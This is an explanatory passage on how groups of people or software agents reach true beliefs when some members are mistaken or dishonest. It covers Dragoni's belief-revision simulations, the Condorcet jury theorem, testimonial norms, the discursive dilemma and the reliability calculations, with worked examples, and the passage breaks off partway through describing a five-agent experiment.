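# Group reasoning when some members are mistaken or dishonest: what it should achieve and what remains unsolved

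## What is the problem of reasoning with mistaken or dishonest members?

Reasoning with mistaken or dishonest members is the problem of how a group of people or machines can reach true conclusions when some members' reports are false and no supervisor knows who is right. Each member holds information that the others lack, so the group can often work out more than any member could alone, but only if members rely on one another's reports. A report may be false because a member misread an instrument, drew a bad inference, or wants the others to believe something untrue. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all worked on versions of the problem.

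In artificial intelligence, Aldo Franco Dragoni, a computer scientist at the University of Ancona in Italy, gave the problem a definite form in the 1990s. *A Model for Belief Revision in a Multi-Agent Environment* (1992) describes an agent (here, a program with its own store of beliefs) that learns about the world partly by observing it and partly from the messages of other agents, who are "not necessarily sincere nor competent". Sooner or later the messages contradict one another. The agent can detect a contradiction from a record of the messages alone, but to resolve it, the agent also needs to know who said what, so that it can give up the claim from the less reliable source. Much of its evidence about a source, however, is the quality of what that source has said, so it has to judge the claims and the sources together.

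In *Belief revision*, Dragoni (1997) illustrates the difficulty with a small police inquiry. A witness, M, states that the defendant, A, was driving a car belonging to S. A denies knowing S. A program starts by giving both sources a reliability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statements are consistent at this point, since people sometimes drive strangers' cars. Then the investigator adds the hypothesis that if A was using S's car, A knows S. The two statements and the hypothesis cannot all be true, so the program lowers the reliability of both A and M to 0.459. It lowers them equally because the contradiction alone gives no reason to suspect one more than the other.

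### Dragoni's six questions

A rule for repairing contradictions may look sensible in one agent and still have bad effects once every member of a group follows it. Dragoni, Giorgini and Bolognini (1996), in *Distributed Knowledge Elicitation through the Dempster-Shafer theory of Evidence*, gave the name distributed belief revision to the study of how a rule that each agent uses to repair its own beliefs affects what the whole group comes to believe. Two years earlier, Dragoni and Puliti (1994), in *Distributed Belief Revision versus Distributed Truth Maintenance*, had proposed criteria for judging such rules "from a global perspective", and had argued that only simulation could show how well a rule performs. The 1996 abstract contains six questions, which its authors trace back to the 1994 work. In plain words they are:

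1. Do the members' rules for revising beliefs and for communicating bring them gradually to the same beliefs?
2. If they do, how long does it take?
3. Can the members find out which of them are particularly unreliable?
4. How far can agreement and detection go, and what happens if most members are largely unreliable?
5. Is the group as a whole reliable, in the sense that it settles on the most credible knowledge?
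6. Can a member realise that it is itself unreliable?

Agreement and truth are separate in this list. Members converge when their beliefs become the same over time, which can happen if they all adopt the same mistake. Even "the most credible knowledge" may be false, because agents compute credibility from the reports they have received, and a false claim from well-regarded sources can be rated highly credible. Correctness is stricter because it requires the group's final beliefs to be true.

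An agent cannot easily judge its own competence. If it disagrees with everyone else, it may be the only incompetent member of the group or the only competent one, and it cannot tell which from the disagreement alone.

Dragoni's groups are an artificial case of what cognitive scientists call distributed cognition, in which several agents solve a problem using knowledge and skills that none of them has in full. In the best-known study, *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) observed the people who navigate a US Navy ship and treated the whole team, with its instruments and charts, as one computing system. On this view, a group can have abilities and weaknesses that nobody could predict from knowing its members individually, because much depends on how the group organises the work. Hutchins warned that a group does not always do better than one person, and found in simulations of communicating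 neural networks that more communication is not always better. False reports are a problem whether or not such a group has a mind of its own. Ludwig argued in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that "we solved the crossword puzzle" can be true just because each of us contributed to solving it, even if there is no thinker besides the members.

### Honest errors and lies

A member's competence is the probability that its own judgement on a question is correct. Dragoni and colleagues called this capacity, and in their simulations they set it as the frequency with which an agent draws on correct knowledge. Estimated reliability is how trustworthy one member believes another, or itself, to be. The two can differ widely, as when an excellent witness has a bad reputation, and the members have only the estimates to work with.

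Low reliability can also mean different things. In the 1997 police inquiry, Dragoni treated reliability as the probability that a source is faithful, and assumed that a faithful source never gives false information while an unfaithful one may still say something true. Learning that such a source is unfaithful is a reason to ignore its reports, but not to believe the opposite. An anti-reliable member, by contrast, is wrong more than half the time on yes-or-no questions, so if the others knew this, they could reverse its answers and do better than chance.

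An honest error is a false report by a member who believes it. The simulated agents in *Learning Agents' Reliability through Bayesian Conditioning* (Dragoni and Giorgini, 1997) make only honest errors, which occur because they sometimes draw "unconsciously" on a database of false statements. A deceiver knowingly sends false or misleading reports. The distinction depends on the sender's belief and intention, so a deceiver with mistaken beliefs may tell the truth by accident. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) examines an intermediate case, the partial lie, in which the speaker only partly believes a statement to be false but makes it anyway in order to deceive.

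The motive behind a false report matters to a listener partly because honest errors may cancel, whereas a deceiver can choose an error that the others won't cancel. Suppose five people estimate the length of a wall that is 100 metres long, and their guesses are 92, 97, 101, 104 and 106. The average is exactly 100. According to Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Collective Cognition* (2002), this is essentially the only picture of group thinking in James Surowiecki's popular book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, in which many guesses are scattered randomly and independently around the true answer and their average comes close to it. Now suppose the fifth person wants the group to settle on 120. If that person knows or can guess what the others will say, they can bring the average to 120 by reporting 206, even though the four honest errors still largely cancel.

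A deceiver can also choose when to lie and to whom. It can tell the truth on nineteen questions and lie on the twentieth, where the stakes are highest, or send the false report to the one member whom everybody else consults. A track record is therefore a weaker guide to a deceiver's future reports than to those of an honest member. Someone who honestly misreads one dial in ten will probably continue at about that rate, but a deceiver can choose its record and depart from it at any time. Dragoni acknowledged that the "real limitation" of the 1992 model was that it did not reason about why an agent had given a piece of information. It would treat a forgetful witness and a lying one the same way if they had the same history of contradictions.

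Honest errors can also do serious damage when they are not independent. Errors are independent when, given the truth, one member's mistake makes another's no more and no less likely. The definition includes "given the truth" because competent members tend to agree simply by being right, which is harmless. The damage comes when members tend to be wrong together, which communication can cause. In the networks that *Distributed Belief Revision vs. Belief Revision in a Multi-Agent Environment* (Dragoni, Giorgini and Baffetti, 1997) describes, a member with some degree of incompetence passes incorrect information to others, whose beliefs then contain contradictions too.

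What would settle such matters is an outside check, meaning a way of learning the true answer that does not depend on the members' reports. The police inquiry shows how much difference one can make. Late in the case a letter of recommendation from A to S comes to light, and the program receives "A knows S" from a special source that supplies only verified facts. By then a second hypothesis from the investigator has involved A in another contradiction, and the program rates A at 0.417 and M at 0.496. After the letter A drops to 0.078, while M hardly moves and ends at 0.493. The contradictions had opened only a small gap between the two, and the letter made it a very large one. (The program did not treat even this source as beyond doubt. It started at 0.9 and ended at 0.829.)

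The agents in the 1996 simulation had no such letter. Dragoni and colleagues compared their group to "a class without teacher, or a scientific community without experimental evidence". How well members can estimate one another's competence under those conditions is a separate and difficult question.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The simplest case in which a group copes with mistaken members is a majority vote. Suppose five members answer the same yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three members are right. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or about 0.346, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three members out of five. The probability for exactly four is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 0.259, and for all five it is 0.6⁵, or about 0.078. These add up to about 0.683, so the majority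 is right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for each member alone.

If each member is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.317, so the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than any single member. The voting rule is unchanged, and a three-to-two verdict looks the same in both groups.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the general result in 1785. In the modern form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives, it concerns a majority vote between two alternatives, exactly one of which is correct, and it rests on two assumptions:

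- Independence: whether one voter is correct is probabilistically independent of whether the others are.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability of being correct, and it is greater than one half.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near the competence of the individual voter, so if that competence is above one half, the majority is almost certain to be right. With 101 voters at 60% competence, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If competence is below one half, the probability falls towards 0 as the group grows, and with 101 voters at 40% the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

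Small changes to the five-member group show what different kinds of bad member cost. The same arithmetic gives these figures:

| Members of the group | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five, each right 60% of the time | 68% |
| Four at 60%, and one who answers by tossing a coin | 65% |
| Four at 60%, and one who reports the opposite of its own 60% judgement | 61% |
| Four at 60%, and one who knows the answer and always reports the wrong one | 48% |
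| Three at 60%, and two who know the answer and always report the wrong one | 22% |
| Five who all repeat the judgement of one member at 60% | 60% |

A member who knows nothing lowers the group's accuracy by about three percentage points. A well-informed liar lowers it by about twenty, which makes the group less accurate than one honest member alone. A liar with no special knowledge lowers it less, by seven points, because a lie based on a mistaken belief is sometimes true.

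The competence assumption can be relaxed to allow for the members of real groups who are right less than half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, note that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, as long as average competence exceeds one half and the errors stay independent. A large group can therefore tolerate some deceivers. If the honest members are right 60% of the time and the deceivers always report the wrong answer, average competence falls to one half when one member in six is a deceiver. With a larger share of deceivers, adding members in the same proportions makes the majority less reliable.

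Dietrich and Spiekermann regard the independence assumption as the real problem. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but it does not make those votes independent, because voters can still be wrong for a common reason. Jurors hear the same witnesses, sit in the same hot courtroom, and may share preconceptions. Adding jurors who rely on the same misleading evidence does not correct for it.

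A lying witness is a good example of such a common cause, because one lie can lead many honest jurors to the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts trials with witnesses who seem honest but lie among the cases where people are presumably wrong more often than right. Suppose that jurors are right 70% of the time when the witnesses are honest and 20% of the time when a witness lies convincingly, which happens in one trial in five. Their average competence is still 60%. But as the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right in trials with honest witnesses and almost certain to be wrong in the others, so its overall accuracy levels off at 80%.

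Dragoni's agents differ even more from Condorcet's voters, because they talk to each other before anyone could count their opinions, and no official does the counting. Each agent keeps its own count from the messages it has received. If three of those messages come from a single agent's mistake, a listener who does not know their origin will count them as three independent judgements.

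## What should such a group achieve, and can it achieve everything at once?

The questions that Dragoni and colleagues asked about groups of agents imply four demands: convergence, correctness, speed and the detection of unreliable members. Two more, consistency and robustness, become important once a group has to act on its beliefs and outlasts some of its members. The definitions are:

- Convergence: from some point on, all members give the same answer to each question and stop changing it. With numerical estimates, the differences between members shrink towards zero.
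- Correctness: the final beliefs are true.
- Speed: the number of rounds of observation and communication before the members reach their final beliefs. The useful measure counts the rounds until those beliefs are true and stay true, since there is little merit in reaching a wrong answer quickly.
- Consistency: everything that the group accepts could be true together.
- Detection: the members' estimates of one another's reliability come to place the incompetent and dishonest members below the rest. A group can fail here by trusting a bad source or by distrusting a good one.
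- Robustness: the group goes on meeting the other demands, perhaps after a delay, when members leave or new ones join.

Correctness can apply to the members or to the group. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish individual members' knowledge from the knowledge of the group as a whole, such as a court's verdict. A court can reach the right verdict even if several of its judges are mistaken. When some members are dishonest, it also makes sense to ask only that the honest ones do well.

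### Agreement and accuracy

A group can be correct without converging. In the earlier example of 101 voters with 60% competence, the majority is nearly always right, but about forty voters will typically be wrong and may never change their minds. A group can also converge on a mistake. Engineers of computer networks therefore pair agreement with a condition called validity, which ties the agreed value to the values the honest machines started with. The two demands are linked only when every member ends up with the true answer to a question, in which case they also agree because there is only one true answer.

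For numerical estimates, a simple identity separates disagreement from error. Let a member's error be the estimate minus the true value. Then:

average squared individual error = squared error of the group's mean + variance of the estimates

The variance is the average squared difference between the estimates and their mean, so it measures how much the members disagree. The identity follows from writing each member's error as the error of the mean plus that member's difference from the mean. Squaring this sum gives the two squares and a cross term. The cross terms add up to zero across the group because the positive and negative differences from the mean cancel.

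Suppose the true value is 10 and three people estimate 8, 10 and 18. Their errors are −2, 0 and 8, so the average squared individual error is (4 + 0 + 64)/3 = 22.67. The mean estimate is 12, so the group's squared error is 4. The estimates differ from that mean by 4, 2 and 6, so their variance is (16 + 4 + 36)/3 = 18.67. Consistent with the identity, the group's squared error and the variance add up to the average squared individual error, 4 + 18.67 = 22.67.

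Now suppose the three talk and all settle on 12. The variance drops to zero and the average squared individual error falls from 22.67 to 4. The group's mean has not moved, so anyone who was going to average the three estimates gains nothing from the conversation. Only the person who said 18 becomes more accurate. The person who said 8 is as far from the truth as before, and the one who was exactly right is now wrong by 2.

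The group's mean can even become less accurate while the average member becomes more accurate. If all three members settle on 14, the group's squared error rises from 4 to 16, but the members' average squared error falls from 22.67 to 16. That average rises only if they settle more than about 4.8 away from the truth.

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) uses this identity to explain why studies of discussion seem to disagree. Research on advice has mostly measured individual accuracy and found that talking helps, while research on social networks has mostly measured the accuracy of the group's mean and found that talking can hurt. The identity implies that the change in individual error over a discussion equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. So whenever opinions draw closer together, individual error falls more,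 or rises less, than the error of the group's mean.

How a group's mean estimate changes depends on who has influence. In Pilgrim and Becker's model, each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and other people's. If everyone has equal influence, the mean doesn't change. Otherwise, the effect depends on whether the influential people are accurate, which Pilgrim and Becker call calibration, or merely close to the average opinion, which they call herding. Calibration usually makes the mean more accurate, while herding usually makes it less so. Very strong calibration can also reduce accuracy, because even the most accurate member may be less accurate than the initial mean of the whole group.

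Pilgrim and Becker then reanalysed 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. Opinions drew closer in 90% of the trials and moved apart in 9%. The data fit the identity closely, but this is not evidence for anything, because the identity holds for any numbers. Where participants had equal access to one another's numerical estimates, or simply talked, those who revised their estimates were more likely to improve than to get worse, even in trials where the group's mean got worse. When everyone could see a few central people's estimates and the mean got worse, individuals did not reliably improve, though they did no worse than chance. Pilgrim and Becker could not measure each person's influence, so these data do not test their claims about calibration and herding.

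Their model also shows how much harm one stubborn member can do. If the person who said 18 is a deceiver who never changes that report, and the other two keep averaging it into their own estimates, both end up at 18, with a squared error of 64 each. The group has then converged completely, and if its members learn about one another's reliability from contradictions, as Dragoni's agents do, they can no longer detect the deceiver because no contradictions remain.

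### Rules for trusting testimony

Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, studies testimonial norms, which are rules for changing one's beliefs in light of what others say. Mayo-Wilson calls a norm "convergent" if it eventually leads every member to true beliefs that they then keep. This use of the word is stricter than the one above, because agreement on a falsehood does not count. Mayo-Wilson also judges norms by how quickly they achieve this or, if error is unavoidable, by how often members err.

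The model is a network of scientists who want to know which of several pills work. Each scientist collects data on one pill only. Specialists on the same pill share their data, but scientists in different specialities can tell each other only whether they think a pill works. For pills outside their own field they follow one of six norms:

- Random trust: adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour in the network.
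- Expert trust: adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour who studies the pill, or of any neighbour if none does.
- Proximity: adopt the opinion of the neighbour with the shortest chain of contacts to an expert on the pill.
- The majority version of each, which follows most of the relevant neighbours instead of one of them.

If a chain of contacts links every pair of scientists and messages always arrive intact, everyone reaches the truth with probability 1 under any of the three single-neighbour norms, and also under the majority version of proximity. The majority versions of random trust and expert trust can fail.

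Trusting a random neighbour works because experts eventually get their own question right from their data, and then keep giving the right answer. At any moment there is some chance that a neighbour copies it, that the neighbour's neighbours copy it next, and so on through the whole network. Given unlimited time this will happen, and afterwards nobody hears any other answer. A majority rule can stop the answer from spreading. In one of Mayo-Wilson's examples, three specialists on one pill ask each other about a second pill, and none of their contacts is an expert on it. If all three start out wrongly believing that the second pill is useless, they will confirm one another's mistake for ever.

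Mayo-Wilson measured speed by simulating about 4,500 random networks of 50 to 100 scientists. When the pills had large effects, which are easy to detect, groups that used random trust took longer to reach the truth than groups that used other norms. When the effects were small, the choice of norm made no significant difference, because the experts took so long to discover the answer that passing it on added little to the total time. Mayo-Wilson compares this with powered flight, which took people millennia to work out but only a few years to spread around the world.

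But if there is any fixed chance of miscommunication, however small, no norm for members with finite memories can guarantee that everyone eventually reaches only true beliefs and keeps them. In the simulations, members then erred most often under random trust, followed by expert trust and proximity, and least often under the majority version of proximity. Asking several people close to the source protects a listener against a single garbled message. The listener has to know who is close to the source, though, so this norm assumes much of what detection is meant to achieve. Mayo-Wilson concedes that identifying experts is often very difficult.

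Two assumptions limit what these results imply for groups with dishonest members. First, every expert has data that provide an outside check on one question, which Dragoni's agents lacked. Second, Mayo-Wilson treats lying as a kind of miscommunication that occurs at random less than half the time, so no agent in the model chooses when to lie.

The model does have implications for robustness, because the four successful norms work exactly when every connected part of the network contains at least one expert on each question. This condition may fail if the only expert on a pill retires before the answer has spread, or if the only contact between two departments leaves. Under random trust, a group that still has its expert will recover from a new member's mistaken opinion, but once the expert has gone, random copying can spread that opinion to everyone, leaving nobody to correct it.

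Here speed trades off against robustness. In the simulations, communities that used the proximity norm learned faster on average when scientists talked mostly to others in their own field, because they pooled more data. But with fewer contacts between fields, a single departure can more easily split the network in two.

Faster exchange of information can also reduce accuracy. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 honest agents who each began with one piece of evidence about which of two possibilities was true. The agents knew how accurate each piece was and combined evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. In sample runs where they could exchange a lot at each meeting, they converged on the truth if they met partners of all opinions. If they strongly preferred like-minded partners, they split into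 two opposed camps, and their beliefs were less accurate on average than when they could exchange only a little. Even in bad conditions, the agents usually gained something from talking, though much less than they could have.

### The discursive dilemma

So far we have treated each question as independent. When the answer to one question depends on the answers to others, the group's beliefs must also be consistent with each other. They can be inconsistent even if every member is honest and reasons perfectly.

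A court of three judges has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour broke it. The judges vote as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

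Each judge's opinions are consistent, but by majority vote the court accepts that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, yet denies liability. This inconsistency, called the discursive dilemma, arises because a different majority supports each premise, and only one judge belongs to both majorities.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgements into judgements of the group, and set three conditions:

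- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of judgements that rational members might hold.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also require the group's judgements, like the members' own, to be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The theorem is that no procedure can meet all these requirements if a group of two or more people judges at least two separate propositions, their conjunction and its negation.

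The votes of the three judges show why. Two judges accept "there was a valid contract", two accept "there was a breach", and two accept "there was not both a valid contract and a breach". Anonymity and systematicity require the same verdict on propositions with equally many supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept that there was both a valid contract and a breach. It follows that there was a valid contract, which the court has rejected. For larger odd-numbered groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs whose votes cancel out. In even-numbered groups, a tie between a proposition and its negation produces the contradiction.

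*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later theorems that make this result harder to avoid. If a group drops anonymity but keeps the other requirements, the only procedures left are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one fixed member's judgements. Majority judgements can be inconsistent whenever the questions include three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, but the rest could be if any one were removed.

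### Ways out and what they cost

A group that has to reach verdicts must therefore give something up. The main options are:

| Requirement given up | What the group does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Votes on everything, and relies on members' views lining up along one scale | Nothing guarantees that the views will line up |
| Anonymity | Lets one member decide, perhaps only when the votes conflict | The verdict is only as good as that member's competence and honesty |
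| Systematicity | Votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion | The deduced conclusion may go against the members' own votes on it |
| Completeness | Accepts only what a large majority supports | Questions stay open, and a small minority can block an answer |
| Consistency or deductive closure | Accepts every majority verdict as it stands | The group's beliefs cannot guide its actions |

Views line up in the required sense if the members can stand in a row so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the person in the middle on every proposition, and its verdicts are consistent because that person's are. Views may line up this way in a group with a strong left–right division, or after enough discussion.

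If the court raises its voting threshold instead, it needs majorities of more than two thirds, which with three judges means unanimity. Any three majorities of that size share at least one member, so a group could accept three propositions that cannot all be true only if some member believed all three.

The group can also collect probabilities instead of yes-or-no votes and average them for each proposition. The averages will still obey the laws of probability. But Dietrich and Spiekermann note that when everyone learns a new fact, the average of the updated opinions usually differs from the result of applying Bayes' rule to the old average. Geometric averages avoid this problem. A court would still have to turn the probabilities into a verdict. If it accepts whatever is more likely than not, the dilemma can return. For example, it would accept two independent premises with a probability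 of 0.6 each but reject their conjunction, which has a probability of only 0.36.

Voting on the premises is the option that philosophers have discussed most. It makes the court's reasons public and its verdict consistent with them, but it can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise has a majority of two to one, so a vote on the premises commits them to it. The employees must also agree on which propositions count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion.

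Whether a vote on the premises is more likely to be right than a direct vote on the conclusion can depend on whether we count correct verdicts reached by mistake. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two methods in *Democracy and Argument*, using the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose each of three judges is right about each premise 60% of the time, all errors are independent, and each premise is true in half of all cases. By their formulas, premise voting gets both premises right in 42% of cases. With a direct vote, a majority of judges are right about both premises in only 30% of cases. But a court can also reach the right verdict by mistake, for example by wrongly denying that there was a contract when there was no breach. If such cases count, the direct vote gives the right verdict slightly more often, in 73% of cases compared with 71%.

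That lead is weak evidence for the direct vote, which does well because it leans towards "not liable". The defendant is liable in only a quarter of these cases, so a court that always answered "not liable" would be right 75% of the time. This leaning becomes a serious fault in a larger court. With 101 such judges, premise voting gives the right verdict about 98% of the time and the direct vote about 75%. A judge recognises a liable defendant only when right about both premises, which happens 36% of the time, so a majority of the 101 almost never does. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that premise voting is better at finding the truth in most conditions. The direct vote is better only when there are few voters, their competence is low and the conclusion is seldom true.

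Their calculation assumes that the judges vote honestly, but premise voting gives some of them a reason not to. In the court above, sincere votes on the premises make the defendant liable. Judge 2 believes there was no valid contract and therefore disagrees with this verdict. Judge 2 can reverse it by pretending to believe that there was no breach either, which changes the majority on that premise. List uses this kind of case to show that a judge may lie to get a verdict that the judge sincerely thinks is correct.

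According to List, a procedure is safe from such manipulation exactly when it decides each proposition only by the votes on that proposition and never lets extra support turn acceptance into rejection. But when the questions are closely enough interconnected, the only procedures that meet both conditions, respect unanimous opinions and always give complete and consistent verdicts are dictatorships. So a group of equals facing such questions cannot guarantee consistent verdicts and also fully protect itself against strategic lies.

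The three judges' case is simple enough to allow one exception. The court could record a "yes" on a question only when all three judges vote "yes", and a "no" otherwise. Its verdicts would then always be consistent, and no judge could gain by lying about one question to change the answer to another. But the court would no longer treat a claim and its denial alike, and a single mistaken or dishonest judge could keep it from ever finding anyone liable.

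## What did the first simulations of such groups find?

In the simulations that Dragoni and colleagues built in the 1990s, each agent collects reports, looks for contradictions among them, and decides for itself what to believe and whom to trust. All the agents use the same procedure, and they do not vote. There were two main results. Communication made weak agents more accurate but strong ones less so, and the agents rated competent members more highly only if the group was competent on average. Much of this follows from the arithmetic of the procedure.

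### How an agent revises its beliefs

In the 1997 review, Dragoni gives each agent two stores of statements. One holds everything that anyone has told it, contradictions included. The other is a consistent selection from the first, and contains what the agent currently believes. When a new report arrives, the agent adds it to the full store and goes through five steps:

1. Find the minimal contradictions. These are sets of statements that cannot all be true, but could be if the agent dropped any one of them.
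2. Build the maximal consistent sets. These are consistent selections to which the agent cannot add any other statement from the store without creating a contradiction.
3. Recalculate the reliability of each source and the credibility of each statement.
4. Choose one of the maximal consistent sets as the new beliefs.
5. Keep the conclusions that follow from the chosen set.

The police inquiry described earlier begins with one minimal contradiction among M's statement that A was driving S's car, A's denial of knowing S, and the investigator's rule linking the two. The agent can resolve it by dropping any one of the three, so there are three maximal consistent sets. A fourth source, B, states that A is a partner of someone called R, which contradicts nothing and so belongs to all three sets. The agent can deduce that A knows S if it drops the denial, or that A was not driving the car if it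 drops M's statement.

When there are several contradictions, the agent must drop at least one statement from each. Later in the inquiry, A says that L is a friend, a source of verified facts reports that L is a cousin of S, and the investigator supposes that if both are true, A knows S. Together these three statements contradict A's denial, which is also part of the first contradiction. The agent can resolve both contradictions by dropping only the denial. Otherwise it must drop one of the two other statements in the first contradiction and one of these three, so there are 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 maximal consistent sets. Dragoni acknowledges that finding every minimal contradiction can be very hard and suggests ignoring those that involve only statements of low credibility.

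The third step assumes that each source is either faithful or not, independently of the others, and that a faithful source never gives false information. A and M start with a reliability of 0.5 and the investigator with 0.3, which gives eight possible combinations. Only one is impossible, because the three statements cannot all be true. Its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075. The agent deletes it and divides the other probabilities by the remaining 0.925, so that they again add up to 1:

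| Faithful sources | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| A, M and the investigator | 0.075 | 0 |
| A and M | 0.175 | 0.189 |
| A and the investigator | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| M and the investigator | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| A only | 0.175 | 0.189 |
| M only | 0.175 | 0.189 |
| The investigator only | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| None | 0.175 | 0.189 |

A source's new reliability is the total probability of the combinations in which it is faithful. This is (0.5 − 0.075)/0.925 = 0.459 for both A and M, and (0.3 − 0.075)/0.925 = 0.243 for the investigator.

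The agent computes the credibility of statements from the same combinations using Dempster's rule, which is part of the Dempster–Shafer theory for combining uncertain evidence from several sources. For sources this simple, the rule multiplies the probabilities, discards the impossible combinations and rescales the rest, as in the table. The credibility of a statement is then the total probability of the combinations that guarantee its truth. A's denial is guaranteed whenever A is faithful, so its credibility is 0.459. "A knows S" is guaranteed only if M and the investigator are both faithful, which gives 0.081. The remaining 0.459 or so supports neither claim. Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its denial must add up to 1, but here the agent can leave some belief uncommitted if the evidence doesn't settle the question.

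Agreement between sources raises the credibility of what they say. If two sources, each with a reliability of 0.5, make the same statement and nobody contradicts it, its credibility is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This holds only if their evidence is independent, as Dempster's rule requires.

For the fourth step, an agent could use the same rule to rate each maximal consistent set as a whole. Dragoni found that this works badly because a set gets a credibility of zero if it contains a statement that only one source has made but leaves out another statement from that source. Five of the seven sets in the inquiry scored zero. Dragoni thought it unreasonable to reject a whole set because one of its sources had also said something doubtful, and suggested comparing the average credibility of the statements in each set instead. After the first contradiction, the set without the investigator's rule averages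 0.473 and the other two average 0.401, so the agent believes both witnesses and rejects the rule. However, averages depend oddly on how many statements a set contains, and they become almost equal in a long inquiry.

### How rejected beliefs can return

In most earlier theories of belief revision, an agent always accepts new information and gives up old beliefs to make room for it, a principle from the work of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in the 1980s. Dragoni argued that this makes little sense when several sources describe the same fixed situation, because the order in which they speak has almost nothing to do with who is right. The 1997 review replaces it with a principle of recoverability, under which an agent should return to anything it once believed whenever that is consistent with its current beliefs.

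Suppose an agent has heard that the lamp is on, that if the lamp is on then somebody is home, and that nobody is home. These statements conflict, and the agent has chosen to believe the first two. It then learns that the lamp is off, so it gives up "the lamp is on" and goes back to everything it has heard. "Nobody is home" no longer conflicts with its other beliefs, so the agent believes it again. If the agent had revised only its current beliefs, it would have no view about whether anybody is home.

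The same thing happened in the police inquiry. The agent had rejected both of the investigator's rules, but it restored them when the letter of recommendation showed that A knew S. Each rule has the form "if some condition holds, then A knows S", so both are true if A knows S. The restored rules each had a credibility of 0.871, about three times the investigator's own reliability.

In *An Comparative Analysis of Different Models of Belief Revision*, Luciano Tamargo, Marcelo Falappa and Alejandro García, computer scientists in Argentina, later compared this approach with their own. They point out that Dragoni's agents never delete a statement to resolve a contradiction, but only change which set of statements they prefer. In the Argentinian model, an agent that accepts a contradicting report deletes some of its old beliefs. If two equally credible sources contradict each other, the agent keeps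 whichever report came first. Under Dempster's rule the order makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

Recoverability applies only if the world stays the same while the reports come in. Dragoni illustrates this with two ice-cream shops, at least one of which is open. If someone tells you that the first has been closed all along, you can conclude that the second is open. But if you see a man closing the first, you learn nothing about the second, because the first may have been the open one. An agent in a changing world would need to know which of its old statements were no longer true.

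### Why reliability can only fall or stay the same

If a source is involved in the only minimal contradiction, its new reliability is

new R = (R − p)/(1 − p)

where R is its starting reliability and p is the probability that all the sources in the contradiction are faithful. Its reliability therefore falls by p(1 − R)/(1 − p), which is larger when R is smaller. This is why the investigator lost 0.057 in the first contradiction while A and M lost 0.041 each.

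The rule can never raise a source's reliability above its starting value, however many contradictions there are. Adding another source to a combination of faithful sources may create a contradiction but cannot remove one. Deleting the impossible combinations therefore removes at least as large a share of the combinations in which a given source is faithful as of those in which it is not. If the source is not involved in any minimal contradiction, the two shares are equal and its reliability stays the same.

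A source can regain lost trust, because the agent recalculates everything from the starting values when a new report arrives. M fell to 0.459 after the first contradiction but recovered to 0.496 after the second, which shifted suspicion to A and the investigator, who were involved in both contradictions. The investigator fell to 0.184 after the second contradiction and rose to 0.290 once the letter had discredited A. But the investigator could not rise above 0.3, even though verified evidence had just confirmed both rules. Likewise, a witness who makes a hundred statements that all turn out to be true stays at the starting value.

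The number of contradictions makes no difference either, as long as the same sources are involved. Two witnesses who start at 0.5 and contradict each other once both fall to 0.25/0.75 = 0.333, and they stay there even if they contradict each other on a hundred further points. Dragoni presents this as a useful shortcut, because the computing time for Dempster's rule grows exponentially with the amount of evidence and the agent can skip the repeated contradictions. But it seriously hampers learning about competence, since a competent agent differs from an incompetent one mainly in how often it is wrong.

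### The five-agent experiment

The 1996 experiment tested this procedure in a small group. Dragoni and colleagues prepared one database of true propositions and another of their negations. Five agents took turns consulting one of the two, each using the true one at a rate equal to its competence. The agents then exchanged information with randomly chosen partners, and the information they held soon contained contradictions. Each agent estimated the reliability of all five, including itself.

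The experiment used three measures:

- Quality: the number of true propositions that an agent believes plus the number of false ones that it does not believe, divided by the number of propositions available to it. The reported figure is the difference between this score with communication and without it.
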